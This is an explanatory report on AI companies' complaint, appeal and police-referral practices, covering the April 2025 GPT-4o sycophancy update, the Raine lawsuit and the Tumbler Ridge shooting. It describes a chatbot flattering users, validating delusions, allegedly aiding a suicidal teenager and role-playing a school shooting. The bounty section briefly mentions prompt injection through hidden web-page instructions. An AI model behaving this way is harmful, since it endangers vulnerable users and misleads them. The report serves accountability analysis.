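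Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The totals are consistent with either explanation. They also can't show how many bans were wrong, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed in 2026. Many of the others were probably fraudsters or automated accounts, but some may have been ordinary users who gave up.

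OpenAI is less open about this. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports and 620 government requests for user data other than content for the first half of 2026, but gives no worldwide totals for bans or appeals. OpenAI publishes separate complaint data for the European Union, where the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms and search engines, requires it.

Companies also differ in how much they say about who reads an appeal. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI said that a human agent reviews appeals against account terminations. In a post on the company's forum, *Account Deactivated by Glitched Fraud System Post-Incident*, a developer complained that "AI-assisted support" had rejected an appeal without a human explanation. The developer could not tell whether a person had looked at the case, and a user with a valid appeal would have the same problem. A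 single unverified post doesn't establish that OpenAI has abandoned human review.

### Paying outsiders to find flaws

AI companies are much more receptive to researchers who find technical flaws than to people with moral objections. OpenAI has paid for 409 security vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. In March 2026, it added a Safety Bug Bounty for harmful behavior that isn't a conventional security flaw (OpenAI, 2026). For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page that make someone's AI agent leak private data. The researcher must show that such an attack works at least half the time.

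The program generally excludes "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, although OpenAI runs private programs for some of them, such as those involving biological weapons. The program may pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm if there is a specific fix. A report that a chatbot slowly makes people dependent on it would be hard to submit, because the researcher would need evidence from many users over months, and the remedy might be a different product rather than a specific fix.

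Google explicitly separates concerns about security from concerns about harmful content. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) wrote that its bounty programs had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related issues, but they directed concerns about harmful content to the feedback button because it records the model version and context that engineers need to diagnose the behavior. Users who report content this way help debug the product for free, while people who find security flaws have a published table of rewards and a team to write to.

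### Google, Meta and what nobody publishes

Gemini users can mark an answer as "Offensive / Unsafe", report a general problem or report a legal issue. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, trained staff review feedback, and the company keeps the reviewed material for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Disconnecting it protects privacy but presumably makes it harder to tell users what came of their report.

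Meta offers more help with social media than with its chatbot. In March 2026, Meta (2026) described an AI assistant on Facebook and Instagram that explains why the company removed a post, shows appeal options and lets users follow what happens next. It typically answers in under five seconds, though that answer isn't the same as a decision on the complaint. Meta's *Generative AI System Card* tells people who get worrying answers from its language models to give feedback in the app they are using.

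Meta also restricts who may complain. A parent can ask it to remove a picture of a child under 13 from its AI apps on privacy grounds. Teenagers between 13 and 17 normally have to make the request themselves. This respects their independence, but it doesn't help a fifteen-year-old who is too embarrassed to report the picture and wants a parent to do it.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are not known to publish how many people object to a model's behavior on ethical grounds, how many of those objections a person reads, or how many change a decision. The last figure would be the most useful but also difficult to produce, since a thousand similar complaints may contribute to one change that staff were already considering. A company could still list the policies it changed each year after outside complaints and explain what those complaints were about, so that readers could judge a few real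 cases instead of seeing only a total number of appeals.

### The channels against the UN criteria

Principle 31 of the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding, lists eight criteria for complaint procedures. The first seven apply to any procedure outside the courts, and the eighth applies to those that companies help run.

1. Legitimate: people must be able to trust the procedure, and someone must be accountable for its fairness. At all four companies, staff judge complaints about their own employer's product. That is normal for a first review, but a poor arrangement for a final one.
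2. Accessible: people should know about the procedure and get help if they face obstacles. The feedback buttons are easy to find. Other channels are harder to use. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* tells banned users to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* asks people to write in English and promises replies only in English.
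3. Predictable: each stage should have an indicative time frame. OpenAI reviews reports "as quickly as possible" and Anthropic answers appeals as soon as it can, so neither meets this criterion.
4. Equitable: people need reasonable access to information and advice. The company has the logs, the rules and the lawyers. OpenAI says only that it "may" give a user details and reasons when it imposes a penalty, and without them it is hard to write a good appeal.
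5. Transparent: the company should keep people informed about their own complaint and publish enough about how the procedure performs. Anthropic's totals are a start, and Meta's tracking helps people with complaints about social media. CCDH's unanswered reports are what failure looks like.
6. Rights-compatible: outcomes should agree with internationally recognized human rights. Outsiders can't assess this without seeing outcomes. A decision that follows a company's terms could still conflict with a child's right to privacy, for example.
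7. A source of continuous learning: companies should look for patterns in complaints and prevent new harm. This is probably their best result, since OpenAI's incident plan includes fixing root causes and Google uses feedback to detect unsafe answers.
8. Based on engagement and dialogue: the company should consult the people who use the procedure and try to reach agreed solutions. There is little sign of this. OpenAI's Expert Council advises on well-being, but its members are specialists, not people who have complained.

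The UN's commentary on the eighth criterion adds that a company can't legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide the outcome alone. If a complaint needs a ruling, an independent third party should give it.

Social media users can already take disputes to outside appeals bodies. Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin received 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which more than 12,000 fell within its remit, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*. The disputes were over issues such as removed posts and suspended accounts. An outside body could handle a ban from ChatGPT similarly. A complaint that the chatbot had encouraged a delusion would be harder to review, because the reviewers might have to read months of private conversation and then decide how the chatbot should have answered.

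The EU may soon require more attention to such harm. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has four months to start meeting extra duties, including assessing risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). However, the act covers only some aspects of Claude.ai, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

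### The flattering update of April 2025

The clearest case of user complaints changing an AI product concerns GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

User feedback was part of the reason an OpenAI update made a model more flattering. OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them with several "reward signals" and adjusting the model to produce more of what scores well. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user who announces a plan to quit a job and put their savings into a doubtful business may well give a thumbs-up to praise and a thumbs-down to a warning.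 OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery under control.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying emotional reliance. The company released the update on the basis of the favorable results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

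OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The New York Times reported a more specific warning in November 2025. According to its sources, staff responsible for the model's tone found that the new version validated users with over-the-top language, and they had a chat channel for discussing sycophancy. The two accounts may describe different people. If the Times is right, OpenAI mainly erred by giving too little weight in its decision to the staff who noticed the problem.

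Users complained within hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. On Sunday, April 27, Sam Altman publicly acknowledged that the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI changed its instructions to the model that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

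In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Three days later it said it would change its procedure by testing for sycophancy before releases, letting some volunteers try certain updates early, and announcing even small updates along with their known limitations. It also promised to treat problems such as deception or a flawed personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was an expert's judgment and the user numbers looked good.

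This is good evidence that complaints can work. OpenAI reversed the update within days, named user feedback among the signals it had been watching, and was not facing any known lawsuit over the update. But many of the complaints were public, and the company hasn't said how much the private reports it received contributed. Flattery was also easy to complain about, because it annoyed people who were not in danger. The users most at risk were those who believed the praise, and they were unlikely to report it.

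### Distressed users and the Raine lawsuit

OpenAI received other warnings about those users. The New York Times reported that in March 2025 Altman and other executives got puzzling emails from people describing extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT, and that Altman forwarded the emails to colleagues. In June the newspaper described users whom the chatbot had drawn into delusions. On August 4, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and said it was working with doctors.

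On August 26, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in a California court over the death of their son Adam, who killed himself on April 11 at age 16. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from talking to his family, gave him information about methods and offered to help write a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while he was using the product, and nobody intervened.

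OpenAI denies responsibility. In its answer in November, it attributed the harm to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its protections in breach of OpenAI's terms, and that he had been at risk before he used it.

The allegation about flagged messages matters for judging OpenAI's incident plan, which lists automated monitoring as a way to detect problems. A flag helps only if it leads to a decision by someone or changes how the chatbot responds. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI had far more information about Adam than any complaint form would have given it. (When a company should report a threat that it finds in a user's chats to the police is a separate dispute.)

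Adam Raine died two weeks before the April update that made the model more flattering, so his parents' case is about the earlier version. The company had treated the April episode as a bad update, but restoring the earlier version could not have fixed what his parents describe.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a statement on how ChatGPT treats people in crisis. The company conceded that its protections could become less reliable in long conversations and said it would soon introduce parental controls. On September 2 it promised them within a month, and released them on September 29. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off memory. They may also receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress and trained reviewers agree. OpenAI also began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer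 before answering.

Parental controls help families where a parent already suspects a problem and the teenager agrees to link the accounts. A teenager who is hiding something can decline, or use ChatGPT without logging in. The improvements to the model's answers probably matter more, because they don't require anyone in the family to act first.

### What the dates can show

OpenAI released parental controls 34 days after it was sued on August 26, but it had probably thought of them before the lawsuit. It had admitted weaknesses three weeks before the suit, and its newer model, GPT-5, released on August 7, already gave fewer poor answers in mental health emergencies, so some of the work must have started before August 26.

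The lawsuit may still have made OpenAI commit publicly and work faster. But the company also came under other pressure before it introduced the controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to it about the death in early September. The Federal Trade Commission demanded information from OpenAI and six other companies on September 11, and Matthew Raine testified in the Senate on September 16. All this happened within five weeks, so the order of events doesn't show how much of OpenAI's response was due to the lawsuit rather than to the press, the regulators or its own staff.

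Dated internal documents could clear up much of the uncertainty about how the lawsuit influenced the project. The lawsuit probably changed little if a plan from July already had a budget and a release date, but it or the publicity around it probably mattered a great deal if the project was only an idea without a team until late August. Discovery might reveal these documents, though a settlement could keep them private.

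Complaints would probably never have shown OpenAI how many of its users might be planning suicide. In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, or about 1.2 million people a week based on the 800 million weekly users it claimed that month. Few of them would have thought to report this to a software company. OpenAI had to look for the problem in the conversations themselves, so finding it depended on its own staff deciding to look.

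### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Users can also complain when a company removes something that may be harming them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many people protested, including some who had built their work around the older model and others who described losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI said that paying users would get GPT-4o back, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal.

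That response came much faster than the one CCDH's fictional teenager received. The protesters were numerous and public, and many were paying customers. The people GPT-4o had harmed were mostly isolated from one another, so a company guided only by the volume of complaints would have kept the model indefinitely.

OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026, that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It also said that users' attachment to GPT-4o's warmth had influenced the design of its newer models, which is one of the few times a company has publicly said how user complaints changed a product. OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o to concentrate on the models most people use, and did not cite users' welfare. By then it faced several more lawsuits over GPT-4o, so its lawyers probably didn't want to keep the model either.

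The users who objected had a reasonable case. They were mostly adults, many said the model helped them through loneliness or illness, and suddenly losing a daily companion can itself cause distress. Taking the model away from all of them to protect a minority is paternalistic. But a user's wish to keep using a product is weak evidence that it is good for them when the worry is that it creates dependence. The warmth some users valued may also be hard to separate from the agreeableness that endangered others.

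OpenAI could have taken both concerns more seriously by giving longer notice and helping people who were struggling. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is still several hundred thousand people. OpenAI is not known to have published anything about how these people fared after February 13.

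## The Tumbler Ridge account: a disputed decision not to call the police

When OpenAI's systems flag a private conversation that suggests a user could be dangerous to others, its staff have to decide whether to tell the police. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia: her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school. She injured about two dozen others and killed herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police.

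The conversations are not public. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to show them to provincial officials, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. Outsiders therefore can't judge how alarming the conversations were and have to rely on what the company has confirmed, what staff told reporters, and what the people suing OpenAI allege.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

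In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI closed the account but made no referral. O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter of February 26 that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold (O'Leary, 2026).

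The user opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the shooter's name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

In an April 2026 letter to a local newspaper, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026). His apology was not an admission that staff had broken the company's rules. According to O'Leary, the account fell short of the referral threshold in June 2025 but would meet the revised one. Both statements can be true, in which case the main question is whether the old threshold was reasonable.

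### What staff told reporters

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the user described scenarios involving gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the scenarios might signal real violence and urged leaders to contact Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI confirmed to the Journal that it had considered alerting the police, so there is good evidence that the company deliberated. The claim that staff urged a referral depends on the anonymous sources.

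Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter Maya Gebala survived gunshot wounds to the head and neck, later said in a statement that 12 employees had advocated contacting the authorities. Her claim goes further than the Journal's account, in which about a dozen employees took part in the debate and only some of them wanted to call. The difference matters because a divided group suggests a hard case, while if all 12 had wanted to call, it would look much more as though the leaders had ignored their own staff.

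A later Journal article, summarized in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, described a wider dispute over when OpenAI should contact the police. It reported that staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met in the summer of 2025 and went through about ten cases to settle the question. The investigators wanted to contact the police far more often than the then typical 15 to 30 times a year. The legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly echoing Altman's views. OpenAI said that over-enforcement could cause unintended harm, such as distress to a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced.

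Mint does not identify the Tumbler Ridge account as one of the ten, so the meeting is evidence of how OpenAI's departments disagreed about referrals in general, not of what anyone said about this user.

Two other cases show how difficult the judgment was. OpenAI had alerted the police to a Tennessee high-school student whose chats looked like preparation for a school shooting. Staff also debated whether to report a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded photos of himself with a gun and a map of his school. ChatGPT reportedly played along for hours. The leaders decided not to report him, and employees don't know of any violence he has committed since. This doesn't prove the decision was right, because he may still have been dangerous.

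### What the lawsuits allege

On September 2, 2026, people who were at the school during the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, filed 30 complaints against OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* reports their main new allegation, that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The plaintiffs say the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, then overruled the investigators.

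Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, leads the global affairs team. In one complaint, a seventh-grade teacher alleges that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman ratified it. Lehane is not a defendant. The teacher makes this allegation "on information and belief", which means she thinks it is true but lacks direct knowledge of it. Plaintiffs often have to start this way because they can't see a company's records before discovery, but the allegation is still much weaker than one based on an internal document.

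OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. Kwon also denied that politics or public relations played any part. The investigators and the legal department both report to Kwon.

Kwon's denial is specific enough that a single email could disprove it, so he would be taking a considerable risk if it were untrue. But in his statement to NPR, he did not name the person who made the decision or say what the investigators had recommended. The plaintiffs could be wrong about Lehane and still be right that someone senior overruled the investigators. If Kwon's description of the reporting lines also applied in 2025, a dispute between the investigators and the lawyers would presumably have gone to him.

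### The threshold before and after the shooting

OpenAI published its threshold for referring users to police two months after it closed the account, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), and published a revised version in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The company told the Journal that, when it made its decision in June 2025, a referral required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, which is much the same test as in the first published version.

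| | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger required | "Imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "Imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
| What OpenAI does | "May refer" the case to the police | Notifies the police |
| Missing details | No published guidance | The user need not state a target, means and timing |
| Who assesses the case | A small team trained on OpenAI's usage policies | Trained staff, with mental health and behavioral experts for difficult cases |

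OpenAI apparently changed its internal criteria before the attack. O'Leary wrote in February that the company had worked with experts on the criteria "several months ago". Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect but got no answer.

If the new criteria were in use by December 2025, and staff had then rechecked the accounts they had closed earlier that year, O'Leary's statement implies that they would have referred this one to the police weeks before the shooting. In March 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Osman (2026) reported in The Logic that Altman told Solomon reassessments were already under way. A company that lowers its threshold has a strong reason to recheck its recent decisions immediately.

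Both versions of the rule require an "imminent" danger, which fits this case badly. The attack came eight months after OpenAI closed the account, so the reviewers may have been right in June that nothing was imminent. An auditor who checked only whether they had followed the rule might have found no fault. OpenAI has kept the word "imminent" but says it would now refer the same account to the police. Its staff must therefore be reading the word loosely or giving more weight to warning signs they used to discount.

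Referrals have increased. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That pace would exceed 800 a year, more than 26 times the 15 to 30 in the Journal's account, though the two figures may not count the same things. OpenAI did not say which countries the cases came from or how many led to charges, so outsiders can't tell whether it is stopping more attacks or reporting more harmless people.

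Other companies have general rules that they did not write for chatbots. Under its rules for Facebook and Instagram, Meta works with the police when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. Google says it may give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes this could prevent death or serious physical harm. Neither standard specifies what a reviewer should do when a teenager role-plays a shooting with a chatbot.

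### The case for calling the police

Failing to call the police about a real threat may lead to several deaths, which is much worse than the frightening evening a mistaken call may give a family. OpenAI had also read conversations that the user's neighbors, teachers and doctors had probably never seen.

Closing the account did little to protect anyone. The user opened another, and OpenAI lost track of her. A ban enforces a company's terms of use and reduces the chance that its product will help with an attack, but it doesn't warn the people who might be attacked.

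Police could also have combined a report with what they already knew. According to the Wall Street Journal, local officers had visited the user's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. In its own lawsuit, British Columbia claims that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the shooting. That is possible, since officers who knew about the guns might have taken the chats very seriously. But they already had reason to worry about her and the attack still happened, so it would be hard to prove that a call would have prevented it.

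### The case for restraint

Very few people who discuss violence go on to commit it, so even an accurate system will produce many false alarms. Suppose that 800 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or one in a million, are planning an attack. A system that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the others would find 720 planners and about 80,000 harmless users. If human reviewers then cleared 99% of the harmless users and kept every real planner, they would still refer about 800 innocent people along with the 720. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how skilled investigators can still send the police to innocent people about half the time.

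A referral can do serious harm. OpenAI supported its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots by linking to a report about a farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Rijo writes that the man spent 54 days in custody before the authorities released him with an electronic bracelet and banned him from approaching his son.

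The farmer may have been dangerous, and the referral may have saved a child. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's side of the conversation. If that is true, it is a serious defect. Police should get both sides, because a chatbot's replies can show whether the user proposed a violent plan or went along with a story the chatbot was helping to write, as ChatGPT reportedly did with the teenager in Texas.

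Privacy matters even when a referral is correct. People tell ChatGPT things they would not tell a friend, and someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may stop asking for help if they expect the police to read the conversation. OpenAI gave a similar reason in August 2025 for not referring users at risk of self-harm. Al-Sibai described in Futurism how many people were angry to learn from the same post that OpenAI might report threats against others. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, questioned how far private companies should have to work for the state.

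Geist (2026) argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that the government should require more openness from AI companies. Without figures on false alarms, the public can't tell whether a lower threshold for calling the police would do more good than harm, although openness would not have warned anyone in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including error rates or referrals by country.

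The case for a lower threshold for calling the police than OpenAI used in June 2025 seems stronger, at least when a user returns to the subject for days and trained investigators believe the danger is real. A referral need not lead police to send armed officers to the user's home, since they can check their records first. Companies can also warn someone other than the police. OpenAI's parental controls already do this for linked accounts, and in April the company announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact. These features would not help with a user who has neither linked an account nor chosen a contact.

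### Whether the law requires a warning

American law doesn't generally oblige people to protect strangers from someone else's violence. The main exception is for people who have a "special relationship" with the dangerous person or the victim. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), a student had told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman. The therapist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

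OpenAI has a good argument that this rule does not apply to it. Therapists have professional training and examine their patients, while a chatbot company's staff never meet its hundreds of millions of users. California also later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, and it is not publicly known whether this user named anyone.

The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI did more than run a website. Its staff read the conversations, judged how dangerous the user was and decided what to do about her. A court could limit the duty to cases like that, so that OpenAI would not be responsible for messages nobody had read. The plaintiffs' lead Canadian lawyer, John Rice, called the attack "specific, predictable, and preventable", in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). The chats would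 be the best evidence of whether it was specific and predictable. According to PBS, the plaintiff in a separate case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University argues that ChatGPT itself should have had a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate.

If a duty to report applies only once staff have read a conversation, a company could reduce its legal exposure by reviewing fewer conversations, and it would then find fewer dangerous users. A statute could avoid this by requiring companies to look for such users, stating when they must report, and protecting them if they report in good faith. California's SB 53 does not do this, because it concerns much larger catastrophes.

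OpenAI's policy on government requests for user data allows disclosure without legal process if the company believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). Federal law has a similar exception for communications providers. These rules would probably have allowed a referral in June 2025 if OpenAI had believed there was an emergency, but a lawyer would hesitate to call a vague danger months away an emergency.

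### Lawyers for privacy, investigators for safety

There may have been both ethical and legal reasons to side with either the investigators or the lawyers at the summer 2025 meeting. The lawyers were defending privacy, which is a moral concern as well as a legal one, and an ethics reviewer could have made the same argument. Following the investigators' advice might also have been better for the company legally, since OpenAI's decision not to report this user has led to dozens of lawsuits.

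OpenAI faced legal risk whether or not it called the police. Someone it wrongly reported might sue over privacy, and a company that made hundreds of reports could expect complaints every year. A missed attack was less likely but could be far more expensive. A legal department that worries mainly about frequent, familiar complaints can easily give too little weight to a rare disaster. It isn't known whether OpenAI's lawyers did so, or whether they discussed the risk of being sued at all.

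### The lawsuits so far

Edmonds and her two daughters filed the first suit in Vancouver in March 2026, against several OpenAI companies, according to Western Standard's *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting survivor files civil suit against OpenAI*. Their lawyers dropped it the next month to sue in California instead. As CityNews explained, Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and British Columbia's law often awards nothing to the family of a wrongfully killed child. Families of seven victims sued in California in April, accusing OpenAI and Altman of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. OpenAI responded that it had a "zero tolerance" policy on using its tools to assist violence and had strengthened its safeguards.

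British Columbia hired law firms in both countries in July (Hitchins, 2026, *Government to pursue legal options against OpenAI, retains counsel*). Premier David Eby said the 30 new complaints in September resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation, which he called disgraceful (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). Kwon had said the day before that the company would continue to engage with the litigation in good faith.

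The province and the Tumbler Ridge school district filed their own suit in San Francisco on September 21, naming Altman as a defendant. They accuse OpenAI of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and selling a defective product. They want a jury trial, a court order to prevent a repetition, and compensation that includes the cost of a new secondary school. The product claim could succeed even if the court finds no duty to warn, but they would have to show that ChatGPT's design contributed to the attack. Sharma has also asked the federal government to change Canada's Criminal Code so that prosecutors can hold AI companies responsible for crimes arising from their technology.

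No court is known to have ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to call the police. If the cases reach discovery, the plaintiffs can ask for the chats, any written recommendation from the investigators, and the messages in which somebody made the final decision. Attorney-client privilege may allow OpenAI to withhold some of those messages.

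## Lawsuits, leaked documents and their effect on internal review

Lawsuits over other matters, and one leak, have made public internal records from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. In several of these records, employees object on ethical grounds before someone senior makes the decision.

### Who approved Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025, Reuters published parts of a leaked Meta document called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. In more than 200 pages, it listed the chatbot behavior that staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025) mentions the passage that caused the most outrage, which suggested a chatbot could have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

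Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, along with its chief ethicist. The standards had therefore already passed the kinds of reviewers that companies often add after a bad decision. The document also stated that its rules did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers. The reviewers were therefore setting the limit of what Meta would tolerate, which may be how a rule that almost any parent would reject was approved. It isn't known whether each of them read the entry on children or just approved the document as a whole.

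Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. That answer is hard to accept in full, because three departments had approved the document for use by the people who trained the chatbots. Within two weeks of the leak, attorneys general from across the country wrote to 12 AI companies, including Meta, saying the companies had a legal obligation to children as consumers, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*.

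Messages that New Mexico obtained for its child-safety lawsuit against Meta later revealed more about the dispute inside the company. According to Reuters, which described the messages in January 2026, child-safety staff had objected in early 2024 to romantic chatbots that involved minors. One employee wrote that colleagues had pushed for a parental control to turn the chatbots off, but that leaders of the AI group refused, citing a decision by the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Stone replied that the state had chosen its quotations selectively and that Zuckerberg had wanted explicit chatbots kept away from younger users. The employee's message is only secondhand evidence of what Zuckerberg decided, but it is much better evidence that safety staff had objected, which the leaked rules did not reveal.

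### Messages about pirated books

Authors who sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books obtained staff messages about LibGen, an online library of pirated works. According to filings unsealed in early 2025, one researcher wrote in October 2022 that using pirated material "should be beyond our ethical threshold". The following April, an engineer wrote that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right". A computer that torrents a file normally uploads pieces of it to other people while downloading it, so someone who copies a book this way may also be distributing it. According to an internal memo, the AI team was approved to use LibGen after "escalation to MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg.

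Staff had raised an ethical question, and Meta took it to Zuckerberg, as a good procedure would require. The public filings don't show how he weighed it. A product manager had proposed conditions for using LibGen, including removing books clearly marked as stolen and not disclosing the use. Not disclosing the use would lower the chance of a lawsuit, but it wouldn't make the copying more acceptable to the researcher who objected.

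Meta argued that training on the books was fair use, which permits some copying without a license. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on this point because the authors had not shown that Llama harmed the market for their books. He stressed that he was not declaring Meta's conduct lawful in general, and left open a separate claim that the company had distributed books while torrenting. The researcher's objection therefore predicted the legal result poorly, but the ruling did not resolve it.

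Judge William Alsup described similar conduct at Anthropic in his order of June 2025. A co-founder, Ben Mann, had downloaded nearly 200,000 pirated books in early 2021, and the company later took at least seven million more copies from two pirate libraries. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog". Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, without admitting wrongdoing. The company emphasized that Alsup had found the training lawful and said the settlement would resolve the remaining claims.

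Alsup also recorded that Anthropic had become "not so gung ho about" pirated books "for legal reasons". It then spent many millions of dollars on printed books to scan. This is fairly direct evidence that legal risk can improve a company's conduct before anyone sues. The improvement was modest for authors, since Anthropic bought one copy of each book, often secondhand, and still didn't ask permission.

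### Whether lawyers had cleared a model to skip safety review

Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, sued the company for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission. At the trial in May 2026, the court heard recorded testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, writes that Murati claimed Sam Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

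Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's, according to Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026). Kwon, now the chief strategy officer, is the executive who denied that politics played any part in the Tumbler Ridge decision. Tasha McCauley, a former director, gave similar testimony and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to a news report that Sarkari Forms reposted.

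If the testimony is right, a claim about legal advice was nearly enough to let OpenAI skip a safety review. It is reasonable to ask a lawyer whether the rules require a review, because the answer depends partly on interpretation. But the chief executive, who wanted the product released, was also the person passing on the lawyer's answer. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by having the legal department send its opinion to the safety board in writing.

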